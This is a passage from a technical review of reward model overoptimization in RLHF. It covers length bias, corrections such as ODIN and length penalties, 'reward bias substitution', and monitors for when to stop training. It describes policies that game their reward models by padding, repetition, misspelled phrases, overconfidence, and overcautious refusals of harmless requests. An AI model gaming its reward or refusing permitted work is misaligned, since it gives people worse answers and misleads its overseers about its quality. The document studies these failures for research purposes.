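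In this experiment, accuracy fell without first rising. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of 476. This is expected when a proxy gives no credit for quality, because optimizing it brings no improvement to offset the harm. Because the researchers chose the features, the growth of those features isn't evidence about what a learned reward model would overvalue.

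Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also saw accuracy fall as reward rose, over 1,302 steps of training with a reward computed by a program. For runs like this, Verma advises first checking the components of the reward and the model's behaviour. Verma lists length as a first check for a different problem, in which the randomness of the policy's output collapses and then explodes. This is one practitioner's advice rather than a measurement of which feature lowers accuracy.

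### Growth during a fall is not proof of cause

Training pushes many properties of the answers steadily in one direction. Once gold reward starts to fall, all of them will correlate with the fall, including the harmless ones. If they were already growing before gold reward peaked, they will correlate just as well with its earlier rise.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI experiment on the same Reddit task that Eisenstein and colleagues used, shows a person's summary of his own post alongside one from a policy optimized too far against its reward model. The person gave his age, sex and city and said he wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees" and ends with a plea to change a "policy" that the person's summary never mentions. Variants of the same misspelled phrases appear in summaries of unrelated posts. The policy's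 summary is also twice as long as the person's, at 34 words to 17, but few readers would consider length its main flaw.

A worse reward model can also make answers longer and worse without the length causing the harm. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a reward model extra input from the policy's internal state, and in one test they replaced this input with random noise. A Llama-3-8B policy trained with the noisy reward model wrote answers 4% longer than one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 25.4% instead of 28.4%. These win rates are corrected for length, so length is unlikely to explain the difference.

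### Splitting the fall by length

The bucket decomposition used earlier for gains in proxy reward also works for a fall in gold reward. It requires answers to the same prompts from the policy at its peak gold reward and from a later policy with lower gold reward. The change within buckets is the sum of each bucket's change in reward multiplied by its average share of the answers. The change from movement between buckets is the sum of each bucket's change in share multiplied by its average reward.

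Most of the fall in true reward will come from movement between length buckets if the policy shifted to lengths that score badly, and from changes within buckets if answers of the same length got worse.

In each of three invented runs, the share of long answers rises from 40% at the peak to 80% later, and average gold reward falls from 0.62 to 0.54.

| Run | Short answers, peak → later | Long answers, peak → later | Fall within buckets | Fall from movement |
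|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.62 → 0.54 | 0.62 → 0.54 | 0.08 | 0 |
| C | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A plot of average length and average gold reward would look the same for all three runs. In run A, long answers were always worse than short ones, and the policy wrote more of them. In run B, long answers were as good as short ones at both times, so something other than length lowered the reward of both. In run C, the shift to long answers and the other cause each account for half of the fall.

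Even if true reward falls entirely because answers move into longer length buckets, that wouldn't prove that the extra words caused the fall. Long answers may also be more repetitive, and the repetition could be the cause. A researcher could check this by sorting the answers by both length and repetition. A fall within length buckets doesn't completely rule out length as a cause either, since a policy could replace useful content with padding without changing the total number of words.

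The method also needs answers of similar length from the peak and from late in training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the late science answers all reached the length limit, so they would fall into a single bucket that might contain few answers from the peak. If the gold judge also gives answers higher scores for being long, the movement term will understate the harm.

None of the studies described here appears to have split a fall in gold reward by length. The nearest is Sahoo and Shenk's breakdown by whether a response contains an answer. Treating responses with and without an answer as two buckets, and giving missing answers a score of zero, the same formulas yield

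change from movement = (0.109 − 0.900) · ½(0.556 + 0.657) ≈ −0.48

change within buckets = ½(0.900 + 0.109) · (0.657 − 0.556) ≈ +0.05

These add up to the observed loss of 0.43. Missing answers account for more than the whole loss, and a small improvement among the remaining answers offsets the excess. The calculation still doesn't show whether the limit or a learned reluctance to answer caused the missing answers.

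*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies training in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model supplies the reward. The researchers divided the starting student's answers into ten equal groups according to how strongly the teacher's reward favoured them. In a successful run, the more strongly favoured groups had a higher share of correct answers, and their answers were shorter and closer to the teacher's own average length. In the run that collapsed, the reward strongly favoured some very long, repetitive answers, which were rare at first but which training made more common.

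When the researchers excluded such answers from training, the runs recovered from the collapse. This is better evidence of cause than a rising curve, and it matches the earlier example in which a rare, overvalued answer takes over. But excluding these answers removes length and repetition together, so it can't show which mattered. The reward also came from a teacher model rather than a model of human preferences.

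### Different tasks, different features

The exploited feature can differ between reward models for the same task. On Reddit summaries, the 2020 policy converged on a few bizarre phrases, while the 2023 policies wrote long summaries that shared more text with the post. The reward model's random starting point may also affect which feature is exploited. On Helpfulness, the share of answers with lists rose to about 50% for three of the five reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble. All five were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds and the sample of text used in pretraining.

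Huang and colleagues list response length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain short word sequences among the patterns that policies exploit. They draw on earlier work for this list and don't measure how common each pattern is.

Response length can grow or shrink. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters on maths problems, using several rewards that included credit for correct answers. The Cosine reward made answers much longer on GSM8K but shorter on AI-MO, another problem set. A different reward made answers shorter on GSM8K. The paper counts all three results as collapses, so the direction depended on both the reward and the problems.

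Length therefore often grows as true reward falls, but not always. It clearly grew in the legal experiment and in the science run, where answers filled all the space available. On XSum/NLI, growing length would have been a misleading sign to look for, because the summaries lost detail by getting shorter. The training data only partly predicts which features will grow. The TL;DR comparisons contained a slight preference for longer summaries, which training greatly amplified, but the Helpfulness comparisons contained no preference for lists.

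## What happens when length is taken out of the reward

If length causes the fall in true reward, then training a policy against a reward that doesn't favor length should make true reward peak later or not at all. This tests causation better than a plot of answers getting longer during training, because the experimenter changes the suspected cause directly.

The one-feature model gives a sense of how far the peak should move. With a = b = 0.5 and c = 1, true reward peaks at a KL distance of 9 nats, whether length is the only overvalued feature or one of several equal ones. Removing length from the proxy reward has very different effects in these cases:

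| Overvalued features | Peak with length in the reward | Peak with length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 9 nats | None |
| Length and one other | 9 nats | 18.8 nats |
| Length and 99 others | 9 nats | 9.1 nats |

Removing length from the reward can therefore distinguish cases that look identical on any plot of reward against KL distance. Partial removal can be enough, since halving length's weight in the one-feature model moved the peak from 9 nats to 62.5. These figures are based on the assumption that the features vary independently, which is often false of real text.

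### Four ways to remove length

The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − k · length(y)

Choosing k, the strength of the length penalty, is difficult because a small value leaves some of the bias and a large one punishes useful detail. Singhal and colleagues based their penalty on the spread of the rewards, and two of their three runs failed. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept k constant and got better answers at a given length, but the paper's own method improved the answers more than the penalty did.

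ODIN is a reward model with two final layers, or heads, that share the rest of the network. One head produces a quality score Q and the other a length score S. The researchers train the sum Q + S on human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and add the term

|corr(Q, length)| − corr(S, length)

This term is lowest when Q is uncorrelated with length and S is perfectly correlated with it. Another term pushes the weights of the two heads toward right angles. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers discard the length head and keep Q as the reward.

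The ODIN reward model was trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and rated. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for ODIN, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, was then trained against each reward model, using PPO and a simpler algorithm, ReMax.

GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to 300 prompts with the starting policy's. Because GPT-4 may favour long answers, the researchers trained many policies with different settings and plotted the best score at each average length. ODIN's policies scored higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model wherever answers averaged at least 210 tokens (the starting policy averaged 220), even though training with the ordinary model used length penalties and reward clipping and a larger search over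 settings. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers to answers of similar length from policies trained with a length penalty.

Since the answers were about equally long, ODIN's advantage must come from their content. This fits the earlier result that even harmless padding lowers α, because optimization that goes into length can't go into quality. The comparison doesn't show that ODIN delays a fall in true reward, because the researchers evaluated only three checkpoints from each run and plotted score against length instead of KL distance.

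ODIN also didn't completely remove the preference for longer answers. The quality head agreed with people on 82.4% of test pairs in which they preferred the longer answer and 45.4% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, so the quality head must have scored the longer answer higher about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The head can favor longer answers while its scores have almost no correlation with length because the extra training term computes correlations across different prompts and never compares the lengths of two answers to the same prompt.

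Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, and they summarize what the other methods did to policies. (Fein and Lamparth also led the tests of newer reward models described earlier.)

One of these methods leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores afterwards. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), Huang, Qiu and colleagues fit a smooth curve to scores plotted against length, then subtract the curve's value from each score. This assumes that true reward doesn't depend on length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates were higher after DPO on the corrected rewards than after DPO on the uncorrected ones, by about 9.5 points for two Llama-3-8B policies and about 7 points for two Gemma-2-9B policies.

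Zhao and colleagues used their fitted curve to train a reward model whose scores don't follow that curve. Length-controlled win rates rose and answers got shorter in all seven settings, including best-of-n, DPO and GRPO.

The fourth method adds counterfactual pairs to the reward model's training data. The two answers in a pair differ in one property and are otherwise as similar as possible, so the reward model can learn the value of length separately from content. Kim, Oh and Lee tested this method in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2026). After PPO, a 3-billion-parameter policy had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% using the ordinary reward model, and its answers were shorter.

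These methods don't work everywhere. On the WebGPT dataset, keeping some reward for length worked better than removing it. Bu and colleagues trained their own version of ODIN on this dataset, and its policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy and lost 31%. A policy trained on length-balanced data won 25% and lost 45%, and its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting policy. Bu and colleagues' own method, which keeps a weight for length that depends on the prompt, won 37% and lost 28%.

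### DPO still overoptimizes with a length penalty

To see whether the peak moves, researchers need to measure true reward at many KL distances, with and without the correction. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues did this for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the implicit reward, IPO applies a squared error, and SLiC applies a hinge loss, which stops pushing the rewards of two answers apart once the gap between them is large enough.

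The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using seven strengths of the KL penalty for each combination of model and loss. The gold reward was the policies' win rate against the human-written summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. They measured it at four checkpoints during one pass through the data and again at the end.

For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL distance grew. With weak KL penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point under the same penalties and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

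Gao and colleagues' 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance, fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. Their best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fit about as well, so these data don't favour either formula.

For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the researchers also trained policies with a length penalty added to the DPO loss. Park, Rafailov and colleagues introduced this penalty in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In the ideal case, it produces the policy that is optimal for the implicit reward minus a fixed amount per token.

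With the length penalty, the win rate still rose and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't relieve overoptimization and might make it worse. The penalized policies had higher win rates than ordinary DPO after correcting for length, but their uncorrected win rates were lower over part of the KL range.

This is evidence that length is not the only cause, although the penalty may not have fully removed its effect. Lamparth and colleagues point out that in Park's own measurements, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 penalized settings. Even so, if length were the only fault, weakening its effect should have delayed the peak considerably, as in the one-feature model. The test also covers only one model size and one dataset, and its judge may have its own length bias.

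A second test, in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), applied Singhal's length penalty to reinforcement learning with PPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Lamparth and colleagues report that the penalized policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues attributed the remaining problem to overcautious refusals, which a length penalty does not discourage. They supported this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized policy.

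### How much of the implicit reward follows length

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how closely the implicit reward followed length. They drew answers y from each trained policy on held-out prompts x and fitted

log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = γ · length(y) + error

The left side is the implicit reward divided by the KL penalty strength. R², the share of the variation that length explains, was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It was also higher for policies with smaller KL budgets. The researchers suggest that a policy with limited capacity, whether from its size or its KL budget, relies more on simple features such as length.

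The result for KL budgets seems to count against length as the cause of falling win rates. Win rates fall at large KL distances, where length explains the least variation in the implicit reward. If length were causing the fall, one might expect it to explain the most variation there. On this reading, policies exploit length early and more complicated features later, and the later features lower the win rate.

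R² can fall even when the effect of length isn't shrinking. Suppose length contributes a standard deviation of 2 to the implicit reward, and features unrelated to length also contribute 2. R² is then 0.5. If further training raises these to 3 and 6, R² falls to 0.2 even though length has a larger effect than before. R² can also fall because all the answers have become long, which leaves little variation in length for the regression to use.

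The smallest model relied on length the most and overoptimized soonest, which fits the idea that length does harm. However, a small model is also worse at judging content, which could explain both results. The regression contains no measure of quality, so it can't show which features made the summaries worse.

### When the penalty does the damage

A length penalty can also make a policy worse when training without it would not have. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8B Skywork reward model and a KL penalty. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran four random seeds for each setting.

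They had the policies answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which have short factual answers, and state how likely each answer was to be correct. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
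| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks correct above wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The fourth row gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't predict correctness. Under the strongest penalty, the policy became more confident and was wrong more often, and its confidence became a worse predictor of correctness. MMLU accuracy held steady, so the penalty didn't cause a general loss of knowledge. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

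Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", meaning that correcting one bias shifts optimization onto another overvalued feature. They argue that reward models score confident answers higher than hedged ones, and that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words. The same reward model has other features that a policy could exploit. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested it on 17 candidate features and found 10 that it rewarded but a strong language model judged to be worse. These included triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. The 17 features did not include expressed confidence.

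The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that optimization shifted toward confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15. Sounding confident doesn't by itself make an answer wrong, so the penalty may have damaged the policy in some other way as well. The researchers didn't directly test whether confidence contributed more to the reward after the penalty, or check whether the policy refused more questions. The 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

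The strongest penalty was also far larger than needed to cancel a length bias. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 8 points means odds of about 3,000 to 1, so this penalty gives a policy an overwhelming incentive to cut 100 tokens. Yet the reward model's scores correlated only weakly with length among answers to the same prompt, and answers grew by only 12 tokens without the penalty. The experiment therefore came closer to strongly rewarding brevity than to removing length from the reward.

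It also doesn't show the usual rise and fall in true reward. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the correction had no fall to prevent.

### Removing a bias or moving it

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy optimized with the original reward to one optimized with the corrected reward. They check whether true reward is higher with the correction and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one has changed.

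| True reward after correction | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Same | Silent non-operation | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a category for corrections that succeed or fail depending on the answers used to estimate the bias. For instance, a length correction might succeed when fitted to human judgments but fail when fitted to a language model's.

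Overcorrection can happen in two ways. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would help. Or it may remove something useful, such as a reward for detail that was part of the reward for length, in which case no strength would help. Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing which is happening by applying the correction at several strengths between zero and full. Their GRPO runs used only two nonzero penalties, and accuracy was lower with both, so they don't show whether a much smaller penalty would have helped.

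Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution. They measure whether score still correlates with length and whether the reward model still picks the better answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such checks can't distinguish among successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

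A small example with invented numbers, modeled on their proof, shows why. Each answer has a length, a level of confidence and an accuracy, all measured in standard deviations, and accuracy is the true reward. The reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, and the correction removes this credit. With the credit in place, optimization at strength t = 1 raises length by one standard deviation and shifts confidence and accuracy, each by its correlation with length among the starting policy's answers. Removing the credit undoes these shifts.

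| Starting policy | Length–accuracy correlation | Length–confidence correlation | Effect of correction on accuracy | Effect of correction on confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| 3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 4 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

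The four cases differ only in their starting policies. They share the same reward model, correction and audit set, so every score computed on the audit set is the same. The third case resembles the GRPO experiment. If a policy's longer answers hedge more, rewarding length keeps its confidence down, and removing that reward lets its confidence rise.

The proof shows that a correction can't be certified from a fixed set of answers from elsewhere, which is what reward model leaderboards normally use. But the four policies in the proof differ in ways that someone could measure by sampling their answers, so the intended starting policy's own answers might still provide useful evidence, although strong optimization may favour answers too rare to appear in a sample.

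The theorem also leaves room for audits to be useful, because it shows that the four cases can occur but not how often. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models with varying amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well optimizing against them worked under best-of-n, and 0.61 under PPO. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the implicit reward's accuracy and the policy's win rate.

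A second theorem shows that one can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring true reward and the other spurious features on the answers of both optimized policies. This is nearly true by definition, because the outcomes depend on exactly these measurements. In practice, the tester needs a reliable gold reward and a complete list of spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that testing a few chosen features can rule out substitution only among those features.

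### Published corrections under best-of-n

To see whether this problem arises with real corrections, Lamparth and colleagues tested two published methods on the five reward models from Fein's study. Huang and Qiu's method uses a fitted curve, and Fein's removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, before and after correction.

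By the usual check, the fitted curve worked very well. Across all AlpacaEval prompts pooled together, the correlation between length and score fell from an average of 0.316 to 0.037 (ignoring signs). Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, though, and there the results were different:

| Reward model | Length correlation within a prompt, before | After subtracting curve | Win rate, curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed |
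|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Length-adjusted win rates compare the answers chosen after the correction with those chosen before it. After the curve was subtracted, the four newer reward models all tended to give shorter answers to the same prompt higher scores, and for three of them the correlation between length and reward was stronger than before. On the GSM8K maths problems, all five models tended to score longer solutions higher after the correction, and accuracy with the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

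The likely reason is that the curve is fitted to answers pooled across prompts, which exaggerates the effect of length within a prompt. Suppose scores rise by one point per 100 tokens across all prompts, but by only 0.2 points among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the overall slope then leaves a penalty of 0.8 points per 100 tokens within each prompt. On maths, the correction would instead leave a preference for longer answers if harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. The ODIN quality head's remaining preference for long answers probably has a similar cause.

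Removing the internal direction worked better, bringing the correlation between length and reward within a prompt closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval. Four of the models then selected better answers. The AllenAI model selected worse ones, although it had already scored slightly shorter answers higher before the change.

Most of these changes in win rate are small, and they don't follow the length correlations closely. After the fitted-curve correction, the smallest Skywork model had the strongest preference for short answers, yet its choices improved. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure confidence or other features in this test, so they can't tell whether the failures came from substitution or overcorrection. They also tested only n = 64, so the results don't show where true reward peaks.

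Of the 30 works surveyed, five show true reward falling in at least one setting, although the evidence in two of them comes from the best-of-n test above. Twelve others report better policies but don't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 don't isolate the correction's effect on true reward. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. These gaps in the evidence don't prove that the corrections failed, and many of the reported improvements may be real.

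### Only cause, partial cause or symptom

True reward still fell under a length penalty in both tests that tracked it. If length were the only cause, a penalty that weakened its effect should have made true reward peak after much more optimization. Length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for DPO on Reddit summaries or for PPO in Miao's experiments, though neither test confirmed that length had stopped affecting the reward.

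The evidence better supports length as a partial cause of falling true reward. ODIN improved answers at matched lengths, and several other corrections raised win rates while shortening answers. Li and colleagues' length factor also turned a loss on AlpacaEval into a gain. How much length contributes probably depends on the reward model, since a correction that helps one model choose better answers can make another choose worse ones.

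The reward model may also favor length because it can't judge content well. Removing length from the reward doesn't correct that, so a policy can exploit another feature instead. Lamparth and colleagues cite one finding that supports a shared cause for length bias and other biases. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues found that a reward model represents answers that exploit length and answers that exploit sycophancy in nearly the same way. They also found that training a policy to exploit either one made it exploit the other more.

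On this account, making the reward model more accurate should delay the fall in true reward more than removing length does. Two earlier results fit this. Larger reward models had a smaller β in Gao's experiments, and the reward models in Singhal's relied less on length once they had been trained to score relevance. Neither result compares the two remedies directly. A direct comparison would require training the same policy against a length-corrected reward model and against a more accurate one, then finding where true reward peaks under each.

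## Predicting the turning point by monitoring features

Correcting the reward doesn't reliably keep true reward from falling, so a developer may prefer to leave the reward alone and stop training in time. To do this by monitoring a feature, the developer has to pick the feature, know how it affects true reward at the values the policy will reach, and choose a threshold before the run. None of the studies discussed here did all of this and then checked whether true reward peaked at the threshold. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) came closest. It set a separate threshold for each part of a reward, but found the thresholds by training past the peak.

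### Setting a threshold for length

It is easier to measure growth in response length than to decide how much growth is too much. Suppose the starting policy's answers average 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 60. The average of 500 answers then has a standard error of less than 3 tokens, so sampling 500 answers at each checkpoint would reveal slight growth.

In the one-feature model, optimization at strength t raises average length to ct, and true reward peaks at t = (1 + ac)/(bc²). The average length at the peak is therefore

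L* = a/b + 1/(bc)

in standard deviations above the starting average. The first term is the length beyond which extra words make an answer worse, and the second allows for the continuing improvement in quality. With a = b = 0.5 and c = 1, L* is 3, or 380 tokens in this example.

To set the threshold L*, the developer could first lengthen some answers without changing their content and measure how much the reward model's score rises, which gives c. The developer would then have people compare answers of different lengths to get a and b, and would stop the run once the average length reached L*.

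The human comparisons are the weak point. Only about one in 740 of the starting policy's answers reaches 380 tokens, so people would mostly have to judge answers that someone had lengthened on purpose. The policy may lengthen its answers differently, for instance by repeating itself where the test answers added examples, and the measured values of a and b would then be wrong for the policy's longer answers.

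The next table shows the loss from such a mistake. The developer believes that b is 0.5 and stops at a length of 3, but the true value of b may differ.

| True value of b | Average length at the peak | Gain in true reward at the peak | Gain when the monitor stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No peak | No limit | 4.50 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4.50 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0 |

If length does half as much harm as the developer believes, the monitor stops training too early and loses a quarter of the possible gain in true reward. If length does twice as much harm, the monitor stops training too late and loses all of it.

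The monitor also stops training too late when length is only one of several overvalued features. With two equally weighted features, average length has grown by only 2.1 standard deviations when true reward peaks, and by the time length has grown by 3, the gain in true reward has fallen from 2.25 to 1.86. With four such features, the gain is zero when length has grown by 3, and with a hundred, length has grown by only 0.3 standard deviations at the peak.

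Sometimes the monitor would never stop the run. On XSum/NLI, for example, the summaries got shorter. A length penalty can also hold length steady while optimization shifts to another feature. In Gans's example with three possible answers, the average spurious score is slightly below its starting value when quality peaks.

Counting extreme answers would work better than averaging in Gans's example, because the share of bad answers rises from 2% at the start to 7% at the peak. A sample of 500 answers would be enough to detect this rise. But the developer would still need some other way to learn that 7% is the point to stop.

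### Thresholds from an earlier run

One way to find the turning point is to examine a previous run in which true reward rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, which they trained to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Their reward had two components. METEOR measures how closely a reply's words match those of a reference reply, counting synonyms as matches. The intent score measures whether the reply does the same kind of thing as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information.

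The researchers trained policies with PPO to maximize one component at a time, without a KL penalty, using five random seeds. They used an average of other automatic measures of the wording's quality and diversity as the gold reward. For both components, this average rose and then fell as the component's score increased. They call the component score at which the average peaks the "proxy point".

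The researchers plotted the gold reward against both component scores for all the runs and fitted a smooth surface. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two proxy points where the gold reward peaked for each component separately. This joint peak was a prediction from the fit, since none of the runs had reached it.

An invented example shows why thresholds can depend on each other. Suppose components A and B each reward something useful, but both also lengthen the answers, and the harm depends on the total length:

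true reward = A + B − (A + B)²/8

If training raises A alone, true reward peaks at A = 4, and the same holds for B. If training raises both equally, true reward peaks when each is at 2. A developer who measured the thresholds separately and then trained until both scores reached 4 would end with no gain in true reward. A safe threshold for length may likewise depend on how much the formatting has changed.

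To hold each score at its proxy point, Moskovitz and colleagues adjust the weights of the components during training. In one version, the policy maximizes

−KL distance + Σ wᵢ · (scoreᵢ − thresholdᵢ)

While a score is below its threshold, its weight wᵢ rises and training pushes the score up. Above the threshold, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down. In other versions, the weight cannot fall below zero, so a score may keep rising past its threshold if improving the other component also raises it. The researchers report that keeping scores within their useful range improved the gold reward.

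They also describe a method that needs only one run. It checks the gold reward periodically and uses the results to search for better thresholds. Both methods locate the peak by measuring the gold reward, not by predicting the peak from the text of the answers. The researchers also chose the component scores and could read each one separately, whereas nobody can read off how much of a learned reward model's score came from length.

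For that case, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* applies the same constraint to the total score of one learned reward model. The researchers again set the threshold by comparing a run without a KL penalty with a gold model. This threshold is hard to reuse because scores from different reward models aren't comparable.

### Counting unusual answers

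A developer who can't name the overvalued features could look for answers that are unusual in any respect. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a short vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from that vector. The model is trained to make the vector predict which answer people preferred, with a penalty for any other information the vector carries about the text.

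The detector compares the policy's answers with the starting policy's in four steps:

1. Compute the vectors of the starting policy's answers, and from these their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the entries vary and how they vary together.
2. For each answer from the trained policy, with vector s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This is an ordinary squared distance, except that a deviation counts for more in directions where the starting answers hardly vary.
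3. Find the probability that one of the starting policy's answers would be at least this far from the mean. If the vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives this probability directly.
4. Flag the answer if the probability is below a cutoff such as 1%. The share of flagged answers is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

This can detect many small shifts that a monitor of any single feature would miss. Suppose the vector had one entry for each feature in the hundred-feature model. At the peak, each feature has moved by only 0.3 standard deviations, but together the shifts raise the share of flagged answers from 1% to about 5%, or from 5 answers to about 25 in a sample of 500. But the share would rise just as much if all hundred shifts were improvements.

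The detector is therefore useful only if unusual answers are usually bad ones. Miao and colleagues tested this on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as bad if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request or went off topic. The trained policy's bad answers were consistently far from the starting policy's answers, while its normal answers stayed close. But in the internal vectors of an ordinary reward model, outliers were often normal answers, so the method can't simply be added to an existing reward model.

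Penalizing distance during training gives further evidence that the outliers are harmful. With Llama2-7B on prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the policy trained with the penalty in 39% of comparisons and those of the policy without it in 16%, and the rest were ties. On prompts asking for ordinary help, the gap was smaller, with 28% preferring the penalized policy and 24% the other.

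But GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the win rates, so neither would reflect a fault that it tends to overlook. The labels also cover only obvious failures, and a confident false statement that stays on topic meets none of the three criteria.

In training against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to stop such a run with Llama2-7B. On two sets of prompts, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness data, the policy from the stopped run had a clearly higher win rate than the policy from the full run. It also did better than a policy trained with a KL penalty, which the researchers attribute to the penalty limiting what the policy can learn.

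This is the best evidence here that a signal from the answers can help someone stop training in time. It doesn't show that MOP can predict the turning point, because the researchers don't report choosing a trigger value in advance. They also don't report how long before or after the peak in win rate MOP rose sharply. A predictor would need a trigger chosen on some runs and tested on others.

MOP did correspond to win rates when the researchers varied how strongly InfoRM compresses its vectors. Weak compression led to a late rise in MOP, and the weakest setting that prevented this rise also had the highest win rate. The earlier *InfoRM* (2024) used another indicator, CSI, also computed from the compressed vectors.

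In the Llama2-7B experiments, policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained against an ordinary reward model. The training objective doesn't guarantee shorter answers, because length helps predict which answer people prefer and so counts as relevant information. Compression may still discard length because it is such a weak predictor.

### Waiting for the evaluation score to drop

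A fall in the gold reward is the most direct signal of a fall in true reward. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. The rule is to evaluate each policy at regular intervals, stop a run after two successive drops in its score and keep the best version.

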